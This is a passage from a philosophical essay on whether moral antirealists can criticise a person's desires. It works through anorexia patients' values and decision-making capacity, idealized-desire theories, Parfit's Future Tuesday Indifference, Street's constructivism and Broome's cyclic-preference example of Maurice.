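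In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) quote a patient whose mother brought melon to the hospital. The patient badly wanted to eat it, but when the moment came her hands shook and she couldn't. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. An antirealist can say that patients like her can condemn their refusal to eat by their own standards, as the addict condemns his craving.

But the illness is often egosyntonic, meaning that the patient endorses her symptoms on reflection and finds that they fit her goals. In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans takes two values from the philosopher Jennifer Radden as typical: that thinness matters supremely, even at the risk of death, and that starving oneself is an achievement. A contributor to the website of Beat, a British eating disorders charity, recalls that being "the skinny one"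 became part of her identity. She feared that without anorexia she would go back to being good for nothing, and she did not want to find out whether that was true.

### Whether doctors may judge the values

If a patient passes the usual test of decision-making capacity, her doctors can override her refusal only by finding another fault in how she decides or by objecting to what she values. Antirealists face nearly the same choice when they criticise her desire.

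Harcarik and colleagues take the first course. They propose that deciding for oneself requires an ability to value, which consists of having values, having access to them, being able to reason with them, and being able to act on the result. A severely depressed patient who does not care what happens to her may lack values. The patient with the melon cannot act on the result of her reasoning. A patient who keeps changing her mind, or whose emotions drive her to refuse treatment she judges best, has trouble reasoning with her values. Doctors may find that a patient lacks capacity only if the impairment is substantial and due to a dysfunction of the brain or mind.

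Harcarik and colleagues designed this account to be neutral about which values are right. They apply it to a man who feels that one of his healthy legs is alien to him and wants a surgeon to amputate it. He compares a life of distress with a life without the leg and chooses the second. He shows no impairment in valuing on their account. It follows that a patient who had considered everything she cares about, and calmly ranked thinness first, would also show no impairment.

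*Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* discusses *Re E*, an English case in which the judge found that a woman's compulsion to avoid food had become "the card that trumps all others". An antirealist might describe a higher-priority value in much the same way, as one that a person lets overrule her conflicting desires. But the judge took the compulsion as evidence against her capacity, because it prevented her from weighing the advantages of eating at all. This gives the antirealist a useful distinction. A value that wins after a person has weighed it against others has some claim to represent her judgment. If her fear stops her from weighing anything, she still has her other values, and she or somebody else can appeal to them.

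Some doctors would instead call the value itself pathological. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that this reasoning is circular when people infer incapacity from the illness alone. Evans compares a patient with longstanding anorexic values to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Both may be legally competent adults acting on deeply held commitments, and both disagree with their doctors about what is worth dying for. *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* likewise argues that a refusal of food can be valid even when food would save the patient's life.

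*The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a compromise proposed by the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. Under this compromise, doctors need not follow a competent patient's decision if there is good evidence that it is a serious mistake about his own good, and he has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Hawkins's patient with anorexia would be throwing away many years that he would find good if he lived them. Toomey and colleagues suggest that the decision does not express his "true self". Relying on the true self is risky, because the experiments described above found that people tend to place whatever they approve of in a stranger's true self. Hawkins's own wording relies instead on how the patient would see his life from a position he has not yet reached.

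### What she would want under better conditions

Philosophers have developed this idea into several theories of idealized desires, which earlier let an antirealist side with Huck's sympathy against his principle. With such a theory, an antirealist can criticise even someone's most cherished value without appealing to a truth independent of all attitudes. Peter Railton and Michael Smith, who devised two of these theories, considered themselves moral realists, but an antirealist can use their theories too.

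Suppose Nora is nineteen and has anorexia. She scores well on the MacCAT-T. She does not feel torn, thinks that being thin is the best thing about her, and accepts that it may kill her.

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), relies on a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this and irrational if it would not. He based the idea on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that a desire acquired by association fades when experience stops supporting it. If Nora wants to be thin because, at thirteen, she connected thinness with being admired, she would keep recalling that people liked her before and that the admiration has turned to fear, and the desire might weaken. Brandt allowed no pressure,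 no appeal to a therapist's prestige and no artificially induced relaxation, so that only facts and logic would influence the result. He accepted that some desires, learned early and deeply, might survive and would then count as rational.

Facts alone would probably change Nora less than an outsider might hope. According to *First, do no harm*, patients with anorexia are often good at listing the risks of refusing treatment but fail to appreciate how the risks apply to them. Some of Nora's beliefs may still be false. If she expects to be worthless without the illness, as Beat's contributor did, she is partly making predictions, including about how other people will treat her, and Brandt's procedure could correct those. If she simply values thinness for its own sake, there may be no mistake to correct.

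In a 1986 essay, Railton distinguished the person whose good is in question from the person who judges it. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who wants a glass of milk but does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. This adviser is not thirsty, so Lonnie's good depends on what the adviser would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids, rather than on what the adviser would drink himself.

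Nora's adviser has her character and history, and also knows what her life would be like if she recovered and what her death would do to her family. If the adviser is also ill, and has Nora's dread of gaining weight as well as all the facts, she may tell Nora to keep starving herself. But Railton gives the adviser unimpaired powers of thought and imagination, and it is hard to see how a starving brain could have those. In that case the adviser is well fed, and her advice depends partly on restored health, which Railton's account treats as clear thinking.

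Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) asks what Nora's fully rational self would want her to do. This self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as possible by looking for general desires that justify the particular ones. Smith, too, treats this self as an adviser, not a model to copy. He explains the difference with Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost. If the player were fully rational, he would cross the court and shake his opponent's hand, but his rational self would advise him, angry as he is, to leave quickly before he hits someone.

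Nora's fully rational self might notice that starvation will end everything else Nora values, along with the achievement she is proud of. But she could also make Nora's desires coherent by dropping the ones that conflict with starving, as Himmler seems to have tried to do with his pity. Smith blocks this by claiming that all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. If he is right, reason cannot recommend Nora's ranking to her unless it would recommend it to anyone in her position. It is not obvious that an antirealist can assume this convergence, and Smith himself thought that without it there would be no reasons of this kind at all. An appeal to calm may reach the same verdict while assuming less. Interviews in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (2013) indicate that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that the grounds of her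 decision differ from the reasons she gives for it. If a fully rational Nora is free of that anxiety, she might no longer accept some of her case for starving.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), equated valuing something with desiring to desire it. On his account, something is a value if we would value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. This explains how an addict can crave a drug without valuing it, but Nora wants to want to be thin and would hate to stop wanting it. So the question is whether she would still want to want it after fully imagining the alternative. She has to picture from the inside a day on which she eats lunch with friends and thinks about something other than food. She might find that she wants to want such days, or she might picture herself not caring about her weight and be horrified.

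Vivid imagination can also mislead. Allan Gibbard pointed out that if we kept vividly picturing what goes on inside other people's intestines, we might no longer want to eat with them, yet nobody thinks this shows that eating with others is irrational. Nora may already picture what a meal does to her body more vividly than most people can. The theory can correct her only if she imagines other things as vividly as she imagines food, and we start judging her values once we say which things matter.

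Restoring Nora's health first seems the most promising condition, but it is the hardest to justify. An antirealist can defend it on the ground that starvation impairs the brain, since Nora presumably wants to think straight, whatever she concludes. But if the reason for the condition is that well-fed people value thinness less, the argument against her desire is circular. Restoring health also does not always change the decision. Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2017), in *Mental capacity to consent to treatment and the association with outcome*, followed patients for two years and found that among those with diminished capacity at the start, decision-making did not improve as weight did.

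### Four objections to idealizing

David Sobel and Connie Rosati, in separate papers in the mid-1990s, doubted that a single self could be informed enough to give the advice. To know what a life is like, you may have to live it, and some lives depend on ignorance of others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of life, whose experience nobody with full information could share. Suppose the adviser instead lives each life in turn, forgets it, and gets all the memories back at the end. She still might not have one stable point of view from which to compare them. Rosati adds that the traits a person needs to appreciate one life can keep her from appreciating another, and that someone altered enough to appreciate all of them might no longer represent the original person. Nora's adviser has to know what eating is like both for someone who is terrified of it and for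 someone who looks forward to it.

An antirealist can reply that Nora does not need a ranking of every possible life. She is choosing between two or three, and some people have lived through both illness and recovery and remember them. They lack full information, but they can correct particular mistakes, such as the belief that the terror will never fade. With this reply, the antirealist gives up on saying exactly what is best for Nora, but they can criticise her desire without knowing that.

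David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a different doubt. People look at a working clock because it is a better guide to the time, which does not depend on clocks. Realists can explain in the same way why we should trust informed and calm judgements. But if Nora's desires are what make things good for her, there is no independent fact about her good for her improved desires to be a better guide to. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealize merely to avoid embarrassing verdicts, such as that Nora should starve.

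Sobel later answered that desires are about things as they really are. Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will refresh him, and if he learned what it would do, he could say that he had never wanted that. His own desire gives him a motive to be better informed, so the antirealist isn't imposing an outside standard. This seems right, and it justifies including facts and, up to a point, vividness, since a person can know a fact without grasping what it amounts to. It is a weaker defence of including calm and health, because Nora's desire to be thin is not a guess about what she would want if she were less afraid.

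Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) develops the worry, mentioned earlier, that there are many ways to improve a person's thinking. We could give Nora the facts before or after treating the starvation, and she could reflect for a week or for a thousand years. *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism*, reporting Carlsmith's point, describes someone who has learned everything there is to know as an almost omniscient being with a brain the size of a galaxy. What such a being wants for the actual Nora may seem irrelevant.

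The antirealist could choose to rely only on verdicts that hold up under most of the procedures Nora would accept as improvements. If she stopped wanting to starve under nearly all of them, it would hardly matter that some led her to become a nurse and others a potter. If the procedures gave different results about starving, the antirealist would have to admit that there is no fact about what the idealized Nora wants. Nora could also use her present values to pick the procedure, but a patient whose illness fits her values might well pick one that keeps her ill. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person has to choose without a procedure to settle the matter.

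Bentham's Bulldog asks in *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism* why anyone should care what an idealized self wants. He says people should eat the foods they like, not the ones they would like after ideal reflection. If a smoker doesn't care what they would want after reflection, the antirealist must either say they should follow those desires anyway, which seems to appeal to the kind of reason antirealists deny, or accept that they may smoke even though reflection would end their desire to.

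A man who loves the mushrooms he has picked, and does not know that they are poisonous, should eat what he would want to eat if he knew. He already cares about not being poisoned, and his informed preference reflects what that concern requires. In the same way, Nora has a motive to consult her informed self about anything her present concerns depend on, such as whether people will despise her if she gets better. But if her idealized self wants something that none of her concerns lead to, the antirealist should concede that its wishes bind her no more than a stranger's would, and that she can ignore them without making a mistake by her own standards.

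### Being grateful afterwards

Recovered patients resemble the person these theories describe more closely than any imaginary adviser does. They have eaten, they are usually calmer, and they know what the illness is like. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women in southern England, aged 15 to 26, with current or recent anorexia. All 29 thought it right to treat a patient against her will if nothing else would save her life. Many had resisted treatment and were grateful later. One said that when she was ill she would have called the idea stupid, but now she thought you couldn't leave someone to die because she was starving herself.

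Their reasons are more useful to an antirealist than their gratitude. Several thought that a patient's willingness to die was usually a result of the disorder rather than her fixed view, and that keeping her alive let her think about treatment another day. But most did not want doctors to use legal compulsion unless a patient's life was in danger, because they thought recovery required some cooperation from her. They resented being belittled or ignored more than losing the choice, and a patient who trusted her parents and doctors might not feel coerced at all.

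Tan and colleagues recruited the women through treatment centres, and their sample excluded women who had died of the illness and included few who had rejected treatment altogether. One participant had turned down a hospital place, and another had chosen not to have treatment after a bad experience. Only two of the 29 had ever been under a formal order, though 15 described losing their freedom of choice in some way. So we can't infer from the study what proportion of patients forced into treatment later approve of it. Evans warns against assuming that anorexic values will disappear with enough patient therapy, and says the evidence suggests otherwise for people who have been severely ill for many years.

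A deeper weakness is that people look back gratefully on all sorts of changes. A man whose family forced him into a harsh religious sect may thank them ten years later for saving him. His old friends think the sect has ruined him, but he is as sincere as Tan's patients. If later approval were enough, any treatment that made the patient approve of it would be justified. Anorexia can also lead people to approve of how it changed them. A girl who comes to prize thinness at sixteen may look back on herself at fourteen as greedy and weak, and be glad she changed.

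As a child, Bentham's Bulldog's brother strongly preferred sandwiches cut into triangles, but he later grew out of it. Bentham's Bulldog says his brother came to see that there was no real reason to care about the shape. An antirealist would say the brother stopped caring. The brother's memory of the change may fit both descriptions, and the same goes for a recovered patient who says she now sees how little her weight matters.

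People also defer to a later self even when its thinking has got worse. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans about patients who had expressed one wish about life-saving treatment while well and the opposite wish after developing Alzheimer's disease. If a stranger had once refused treatment but now seemed happy and asked for it, 78% would treat her, but only 59% would if the patient was their own future self. Most people evidently side with the later wish for some reason other than thinking it better informed, and they trust it less when it overrules what they want now.

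Hindsight is stronger evidence when the person can say what she got wrong. If a recovered patient reports that she had expected to be good for nothing and wasn't, or that the terror faded, she is correcting predictions she made while ill, by a standard she held then. The man in the sect may likewise be able to name things he mistakenly feared about it, or he may only be able to say that he now loves what he used to hate. Still, he may have false beliefs that he will never examine, and a recovered patient may have lost something she once prized and cannot now miss.

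### Gibbard's coherent anorexic

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard imagines a woman who would rather starve to death than have a figure full enough to keep her alive, and who makes none of the mistakes discussed so far. She knows all the facts and has imagined the alternatives. Her preferences are consistent, and she would keep them however long she reflected. She has no buried wish that anyone could appeal to. Gibbard later added the example of an equally consistent Caligula, who wants to torture people.

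Gibbard thinks we may still call her irrational. On his expressivist theory, calling a choice irrational expresses one's acceptance of norms that forbid it, and those norms can apply to someone who has no wish to eat. An observer who says that it makes no sense for her to starve is rejecting starvation for the sake of a figure, not describing a flaw in her reasoning. He rejects it for anyone, including himself if he ever came to want what she wants.

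This lets the antirealist call the woman irrational, a word that external criticism seemed unable to support. But she accepts norms that require her to starve, and she can call the observer irrational in the same sense. Gibbard recognises that someone who calls a person irrational to her face is also demanding that she agree, and that the speaker needs some basis for that demand. The observer can usually find one in something the listener already accepts. This woman accepts nothing he could use, so his remark still expresses what he thinks of her choice but gives her no reason she could recognise.

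The antirealist can still grieve over the friendships and decades the woman is giving up. Like a quasi-realist, he can call her death a terrible waste without adding "for me". He can refuse to treat her as a good judge of what a body is for. He can also apply his norms to himself by asking his family now to have him treated if he ever falls ill in this way, whatever he says then. But he can't tell her that she would agree with him if she thought harder, since Gibbard has stipulated that she would not.

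That last remark is often true of real patients, which makes the stipulation hard to keep in mind. Someone who reads about Gibbard's woman is likely to picture a frightened nineteen-year-old who has not thought about her future, and to feel sure that she has made some mistake. With an actual patient, it would be reckless to conclude that she had made none. Many of the people Tan interviewed had refused treatment with apparent conviction and later changed their minds.

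The observer can think the desire of Gibbard's woman is irrational without deciding whether anyone may force her to eat. He may also believe that competent adults are entitled to refuse treatment for bad reasons, as many people do about the Jehovah's Witness. Or he may hold that preventing such a death matters more than her consent, but then he is overruling her by his own values and should not claim to be acting on hers.

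## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, and the wish to eat a car

Gibbard's woman wants a particular figure, and even an observer who thinks her choice terrible can see what she is choosing. Philosophers have also invented people whose desires seem pointless and conflict with nothing else in their minds. If antirealists can criticise a desire only by appeal to something else the person cares about, they should have no way to criticise these desires.

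The best known of these people appears in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. He cares a great deal, and equally, about the quality of his experiences on every future day, except that he doesn't care at all what he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He isn't superstitious about Tuesdays, and he knows that he will regret the choice, but he doesn't care about the regret either. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell quotes Parfit's verdict: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

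Marta's preference reversed as the cigarette came near, but at the party she still cared about things that smoking would harm. On Monday, this man cares about nothing that the operation would harm, as long as the pain is over by midnight on Tuesday.

### The agony argument

Parfit later turned a similar case against subjectivism about reasons. The argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), runs roughly as follows:

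1. I know that some future event will put me in agony.
2. I might have no desire now to avoid this agony, even after learning all the facts and thinking as clearly as anyone could.
3. If subjectivism is true, I would then have no reason to want to avoid the agony and no reason to try.
4. But everybody has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and to try to avoid it.
5. So subjectivism is false.

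Parfit argues that step 2 is possible even though a state that I did not strongly want to escape would hardly be agony, because the desire to escape need not begin before the agony does. Someone can know that he will be desperate on Tuesday for the pain to stop, and not care about this on Monday.

Subjectivists have long faced a similar complaint, that they cannot give everyone a reason to be moral. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, observes that many of them accept this and are willing to say that a person who cares nothing for morality has no reason to follow it. It is much harder to say that a person who doesn't care about their own agony has no reason to avoid it.

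This argument doesn't threaten every antirealist. An error theorist about morality alone can accept step 4 as a truth about prudence. An expressivist can assert it too, because on that view the assertion expresses a concern about everybody's future pain, including that of people who lack the concern. Parfit's target is anyone who says, as Sharon Street does, that a person's own attitudes settle what that person has reason to do.

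### How Street gets reasons out of valuing

Street illustrates her constructivism with the example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else. A calculator would help, but Ann sees no reason to buy one. Street thinks Ann has a reason anyway, because it follows from what Ann values and the facts about calculators.

The step depends on Street's claim that seeing a reason to take the necessary means is part of valuing anything. Suppose Ann knew all the facts and said that counting grass mattered more than anything, that she needed a calculator to continue, and that she had no reason to get one. Street would say that Ann does not really value counting grass, rather than that she is mistaken about calculators. So the rule that we should take the means to our ends binds Ann even if there is no stance-independent truth behind it and she has no extra desire to be efficient.

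But the nature of valuing does not determine what Ann should value, and if counting grass fits with everything else she cares about, she has good reason to count. Street accepts this conclusion, which many philosophers would take as a refutation of the theory. Her 2009 essay *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* applies the same reasoning to Parfit's man. He has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday only if something in his own outlook gives him one, and Parfit's short description leaves much of that outlook unspecified.

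### Living through a Tuesday

Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out two ways in which Street fills in the details.

In one version, the man is indifferent to pain on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday is in the future. On Monday he books the operation for the next day, and if he is sensible he also makes it hard to cancel, because he knows he will change his mind. When Tuesday begins, he cares about his pain as anyone would, and he pleads with the hospital to call off the operation his earlier self arranged. Chappell remarks that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday.

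This man is easy to criticise, since his plans fail unless he locks himself into them, and he does something to his Tuesday self that he will then protest against. It is less clear that these criticisms give his Tuesday preference authority over his indifference on other days. He is content with the arrangement six days out of seven, so if the longer-lasting preference had authority, it would be the indifference. Lenman's bargain between a person's different outlooks gives the Tuesday preference better support, because the man can't justify to himself at all times a booking that he will beg to cancel. But Parfit's man doesn't care about his regret, so he has no motive to make the bargain.

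In the other version, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and gives him a strange evolutionary history that has left him with a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Indy books a Tuesday operation as naturally as other people book one for a day when the anaesthetist is working. He feels the knife but stays calm, and he never wishes, before, during or after the operation, that he had chosen differently. Street thinks he is very strange but makes no mistake.

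Chappell objects that Indy seems reasonable only because he has stopped suffering. If he were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that his pain no longer bothered him. His preference may therefore reflect a difference in how the pain feels to him, and anybody might prefer to have an operation when it wouldn't bother them. In Parfit's example, the man's preference was supposed to depend only on the date. Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same all week and he is indifferent to pain on a day that he thinks of as Tuesday. If he wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, a Tuesday pain would be as agonising to him as any other.

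Chappell separates this man from Indy by imagining a machine that can produce the complete experience of suffering. Each man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, after being brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays picks Tuesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks sane.

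This does show that Indy's calm cannot make the man Parfit had in mind seem reasonable. Street could still decline to call that man mistaken. She could say that he will suffer horribly and that she would do a lot to stop him, but that nothing he cares about on Monday counts against his choice. Chappell and many others still find the choice irrational, and they don't think the man's consistency is a defence.

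It is unclear how far to trust this reaction. One commenter on Chappell's post agreed that the man in the third version seemed irrational, but worried that this impression depended on details the commenter was filling in himself, which the story leaves open and careful thought might rule out. It is hard to picture someone who screams in pain all morning and then stops minding the pain when a nurse tells him the date.

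### Whether an arbitrary exception is a mistake

In his book, Chappell argues that the man goes wrong because pain feels no different on Tuesdays and there is some rational pressure to treat like cases alike. Michael Smith, who devised one of the theories of idealized desire applied to Nora, argued similarly that the man's desires would be more coherent and unified without the exception. This diagnosis should suit antirealists, because on it the mistake lies only in combining two attitudes, caring about pain on six days of the week and ignoring it on the seventh.

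Chappell thinks it doesn't go far enough. The man could get rid of the exception by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, which would make his attitudes uniform but leave him in a worse state than before. Chappell concludes that consistency is not enough and that the man has to respond to what is bad about agony. An antirealist can instead distinguish the two repairs by how much of the man's outlook each would change. He already cares a great deal about the other six days, so giving up that concern would change far more than giving up the exception. A similar test favoured Huck's sympathy over his principle, and this one gives the answer most people want, provided that the exception needs repair in the first place.

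Parfit denied that subjectivists are entitled to call the man's preference arbitrary. As Sobel explains his reasoning, almost everyone prefers the less painful of two ordeals, and nobody calls this preference arbitrary. Anyone who calls the man's preference arbitrary must therefore hold that an ordeal's being less painful is a reason to mind it less, but its falling on a Tuesday is not. Those are claims about which features of pain deserve our concern, whatever we happen to want, and subjectivists deny that there are any truths of this kind.

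The charge of arbitrariness may also apply too widely. Chappell reports an earlier argument of Parfit's against rational egoism, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. An egoist can say that my pain matters equally whenever I have it, because the timing doesn't change how it feels. But whether a pain is mine or a stranger's doesn't change how it feels either. So someone who condemns the Tuesday man because pain feels the same on every day should also condemn himself for minding his own toothache more than a stranger's. Parfit was glad to push people toward that conclusion. Anyone who resists it must say that the difference between me and a stranger may matter to me while the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday may not. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from how the pain feels.

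### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome argued that even the most modest rules of consistency depend on a view about which differences matter. His essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) contrasts extreme followers of Hume, who think that rationality does not constrain preferences at all, with moderate ones, who think that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. A standard example of an irrational combination is preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity.

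*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. A familiar way to show what is wrong with such a cycle is to suppose that he has a ticket to Rome and will pay £10 for any change he prefers. He pays to stay at home, then to go mountaineering, then to go to Rome, which leaves him where he started but £30 poorer. A moderate Humean can call this a fault without judging which of the three options is better.

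But Maurice explains that he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, though not if he could have gone to Rome. So for him the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, and he can rank the four outcomes without a cycle. From best to worst, they are staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

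Mamou cites a case from the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples she politely takes the small one. Nobody would call her irrational, even though her choices form a cycle.

The trouble is that anyone with cyclical preferences can use the same defence, by describing each outcome together with the option they turned down:

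| Offer | Maurice takes | Maurice turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home in place of Rome | Rome in place of home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome in place of mountaineering | Mountaineering in place of Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering in place of home | Home in place of mountaineering |

None of the six outcomes in the table occurs in more than one choice. A cycle needs some outcomes to recur, so when outcomes are described this way, no set of choices between pairs can form a cycle and violate transitivity, however senseless the choices are.

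To prevent this, Broome thinks, we need a rule about which differences count. We might treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we might let any difference make outcomes distinct, but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational. Either rule condemns some preferences taken by themselves, and Humeans deny that preferences can be condemned in this way. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

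James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference. Maurice's choices make sense if he minds looking like a coward, but they are irrational if he never noticed the cycle, or noticed and didn't care. To check, Dreier would ask whether Maurice ranks staying at home in place of Rome above mountaineering, a choice nobody could ever offer him.

Mamou finds Dreier's check unreliable. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. Going to Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing and prefers it to staying at home, even when staying at home means turning down Rome, so she fails the check, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the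 person choosing. It therefore can't determine whether the description is legitimate, and moderate Humeans can keep their rules of consistency.

Even if Dreier's check fails, his question about what Maurice cares about seems the right one for an antirealist to ask, because the answer is a fact about Maurice. Many people who choose in a circle do so by oversight, and would be embarrassed to have paid £30 for nothing. The consistency rule still applies to them, but not to a person who sincerely cares about a silly difference, as Parfit's man does. He says that agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday are different things to him, and they are. A consistency rule that allows Maurice's choices because he cares about a difference also allows the Tuesday man's. To count the Tuesday man as irrational, the rule would need to include the judgement that the day of the week is not worth caring about.

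### Whether Tuesday's pain counts on Monday

Sobel answers the agony argument by appealing to what the man will care about on Tuesday, which may count against the booking even if nothing he cares about on Monday does. He agrees with Parfit that we always have a reason to avoid our own future agony, and argues that subjectivists can explain why.

Sobel begins with what agony is. Parfit held that a sensation is painful in the relevant sense only because we dislike it, and that we have no reason to like or dislike the sensations we do. But he denied that disliking is a kind of desire, because a desire can concern the future and can be fulfilled, whereas we can dislike only what we are feeling now, and it makes no sense to call a dislike fulfilled. Sobel replies that there are many kinds of desire, and that liking may be one that concerns only present experience. He thinks subjectivists who favour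 informed desires should be especially happy to count it, because nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

He then adds what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, according to which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help himself get it. On Tuesday the man will have a strong reason to be out of agony, so on Monday he has a reason to book the Wednesday operation.

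Sobel does not expect information alone to make the man care about pain on future Tuesdays. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick noted that people usually neglect a future pain because they foresee it without feeling it in advance, and that an accurate impression of the pain would make most of them care. But Sidgwick thought someone might remain unmoved even then, and Sobel agrees. Sobel therefore makes the principle part of what it is to deliberate well, as transitivity is.

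Parfit would object that the man never accepted the transfer principle. Sobel answers that subjectivists cannot make everything depend on a person's desires. The claim that desires give reasons does not depend on anybody's wanting it to be true, nor does the rule that we should take the means to our ends. Like that rule, the transfer principle serves whatever a person will care about, without determining what he should care about. Sobel is willing to give up the name "subjectivism" if Parfit refuses to apply it to the result.

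Other subjectivists are not persuaded. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that the argument assumes what it should prove. Sobel says that by following the principle a person serves his own concerns, but the dispute is about whether his future concerns are among those he should serve now. The fact that they will be *his* concerns doesn't settle this. My birthday in ten years will be mine too, but that gives me no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines learning that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He has no moral objection to such a life, but it doesn't attract him, and he doubts that he must start working towards it.

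Shemmer's view lies between Sobel's and that of subjectivists who, like Street, count only present attitudes. He describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock near the edge of a cliff without a rope. If the hiker falls, he may spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, cursing his younger self. The hiker says he couldn't care less. Shemmer thinks people often misjudge what they care about, and that this gives them reason to adopt stable policies towards their own future instead of going only by what seems to matter at the moment. Future pain counts in the present for someone with good reason to have such a policy, though how much it counts can vary from person to person.

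Many real people who neglect their health are probably like the hiker, and could accept this criticism as their own. Parfit's man has not misjudged what he cares about, because Parfit imagined him without any concern for pain on future Tuesdays. Sobel can still criticise him, but Shemmer apparently cannot unless one of the man's other concerns supports a policy that covers Tuesdays. Shemmer notes that subjectivists' intuitions differ even about agony. Some find it obvious that future agony always gives us a reason now, others think it never does by itself, and Shemmer thinks most of us believe the answer is "sometimes".

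Chappell, a realist, doubts that Sobel's principle gives Parfit everything he asked for. It may give the man a reason to act, but not a reason to *want* to avoid agony. And it gives him a reason to act only because he will happen to want the agony to stop. If he were going to want agony just as strongly, without enjoying it, the principle would give him an equally good reason to arrange some. Chappell finds this troubling because he thinks agony merits a desire that it stop, not a desire to have it. This is his basic disagreement with the subjectivists. A subjectivist who accepts that Ann has reason to count grass has already accepted that desires can give reasons however odd they are.

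### Whether the agony is bad for him

Even if the Tuesday man has no reason on Monday to avoid the agony, an antirealist might say that it will be bad for him. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, offers a theory of well-being that fits this judgment, though it makes no direct claim about reasons. On this theory, something is good for a person, so far as their attitudes can make it so, if they are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for them if they are disposed to take displeasure in it.

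He motivates the theory with three violinists who play at the same party. Newbie expects the guests not to listen and would be thrilled if they did. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate to be without one. Paycheck wants only to be paid. Newbie and Diva both prefer that people listen, but being listened to is very good for Newbie and makes little difference to Diva, while being ignored is very bad for Diva and hardly matters to Newbie. What each woman would take pleasure or displeasure in explains this difference, which a bare preference doesn't.

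By this standard the agony is bad for the man who wakes on Tuesday and tries to cancel, and for the man in Chappell's machine. It may not be bad for Indy, if his detachment means he feels no displeasure. So an antirealist can call a desire harmful on the basis of the person's own responses, without taking a view on whether pain is objectively bad. But the first man may answer that he doesn't care what is bad for him on Tuesdays, and the theory does not imply that he must.

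According to Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, wanting something is being disposed to feel pleasure in what you imagine when you imagine having it. If aversion works the same way, a man who says he doesn't care about next Tuesday's operation, but shudders whenever he pictures it, is averse to it. He would be mistaken about his own concerns, like the people Shemmer describes. A man who pictures the whole operation and feels nothing would escape this criticism as well.

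### Radios, cars and colons

Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though not to hear anything. The man isn't neglecting his future. Hubin thought he had an urge but didn't value what it drove him to do, and if he gets no pleasure from the radios being on, Pallies's theory implies that having them on does him no good. But suppose he comes to think it important that radios are on, plans his walks to pass more of them and grieves when one breaks. He is then in the same position as Ann, and Street would say that he has reason to keep turning them on.

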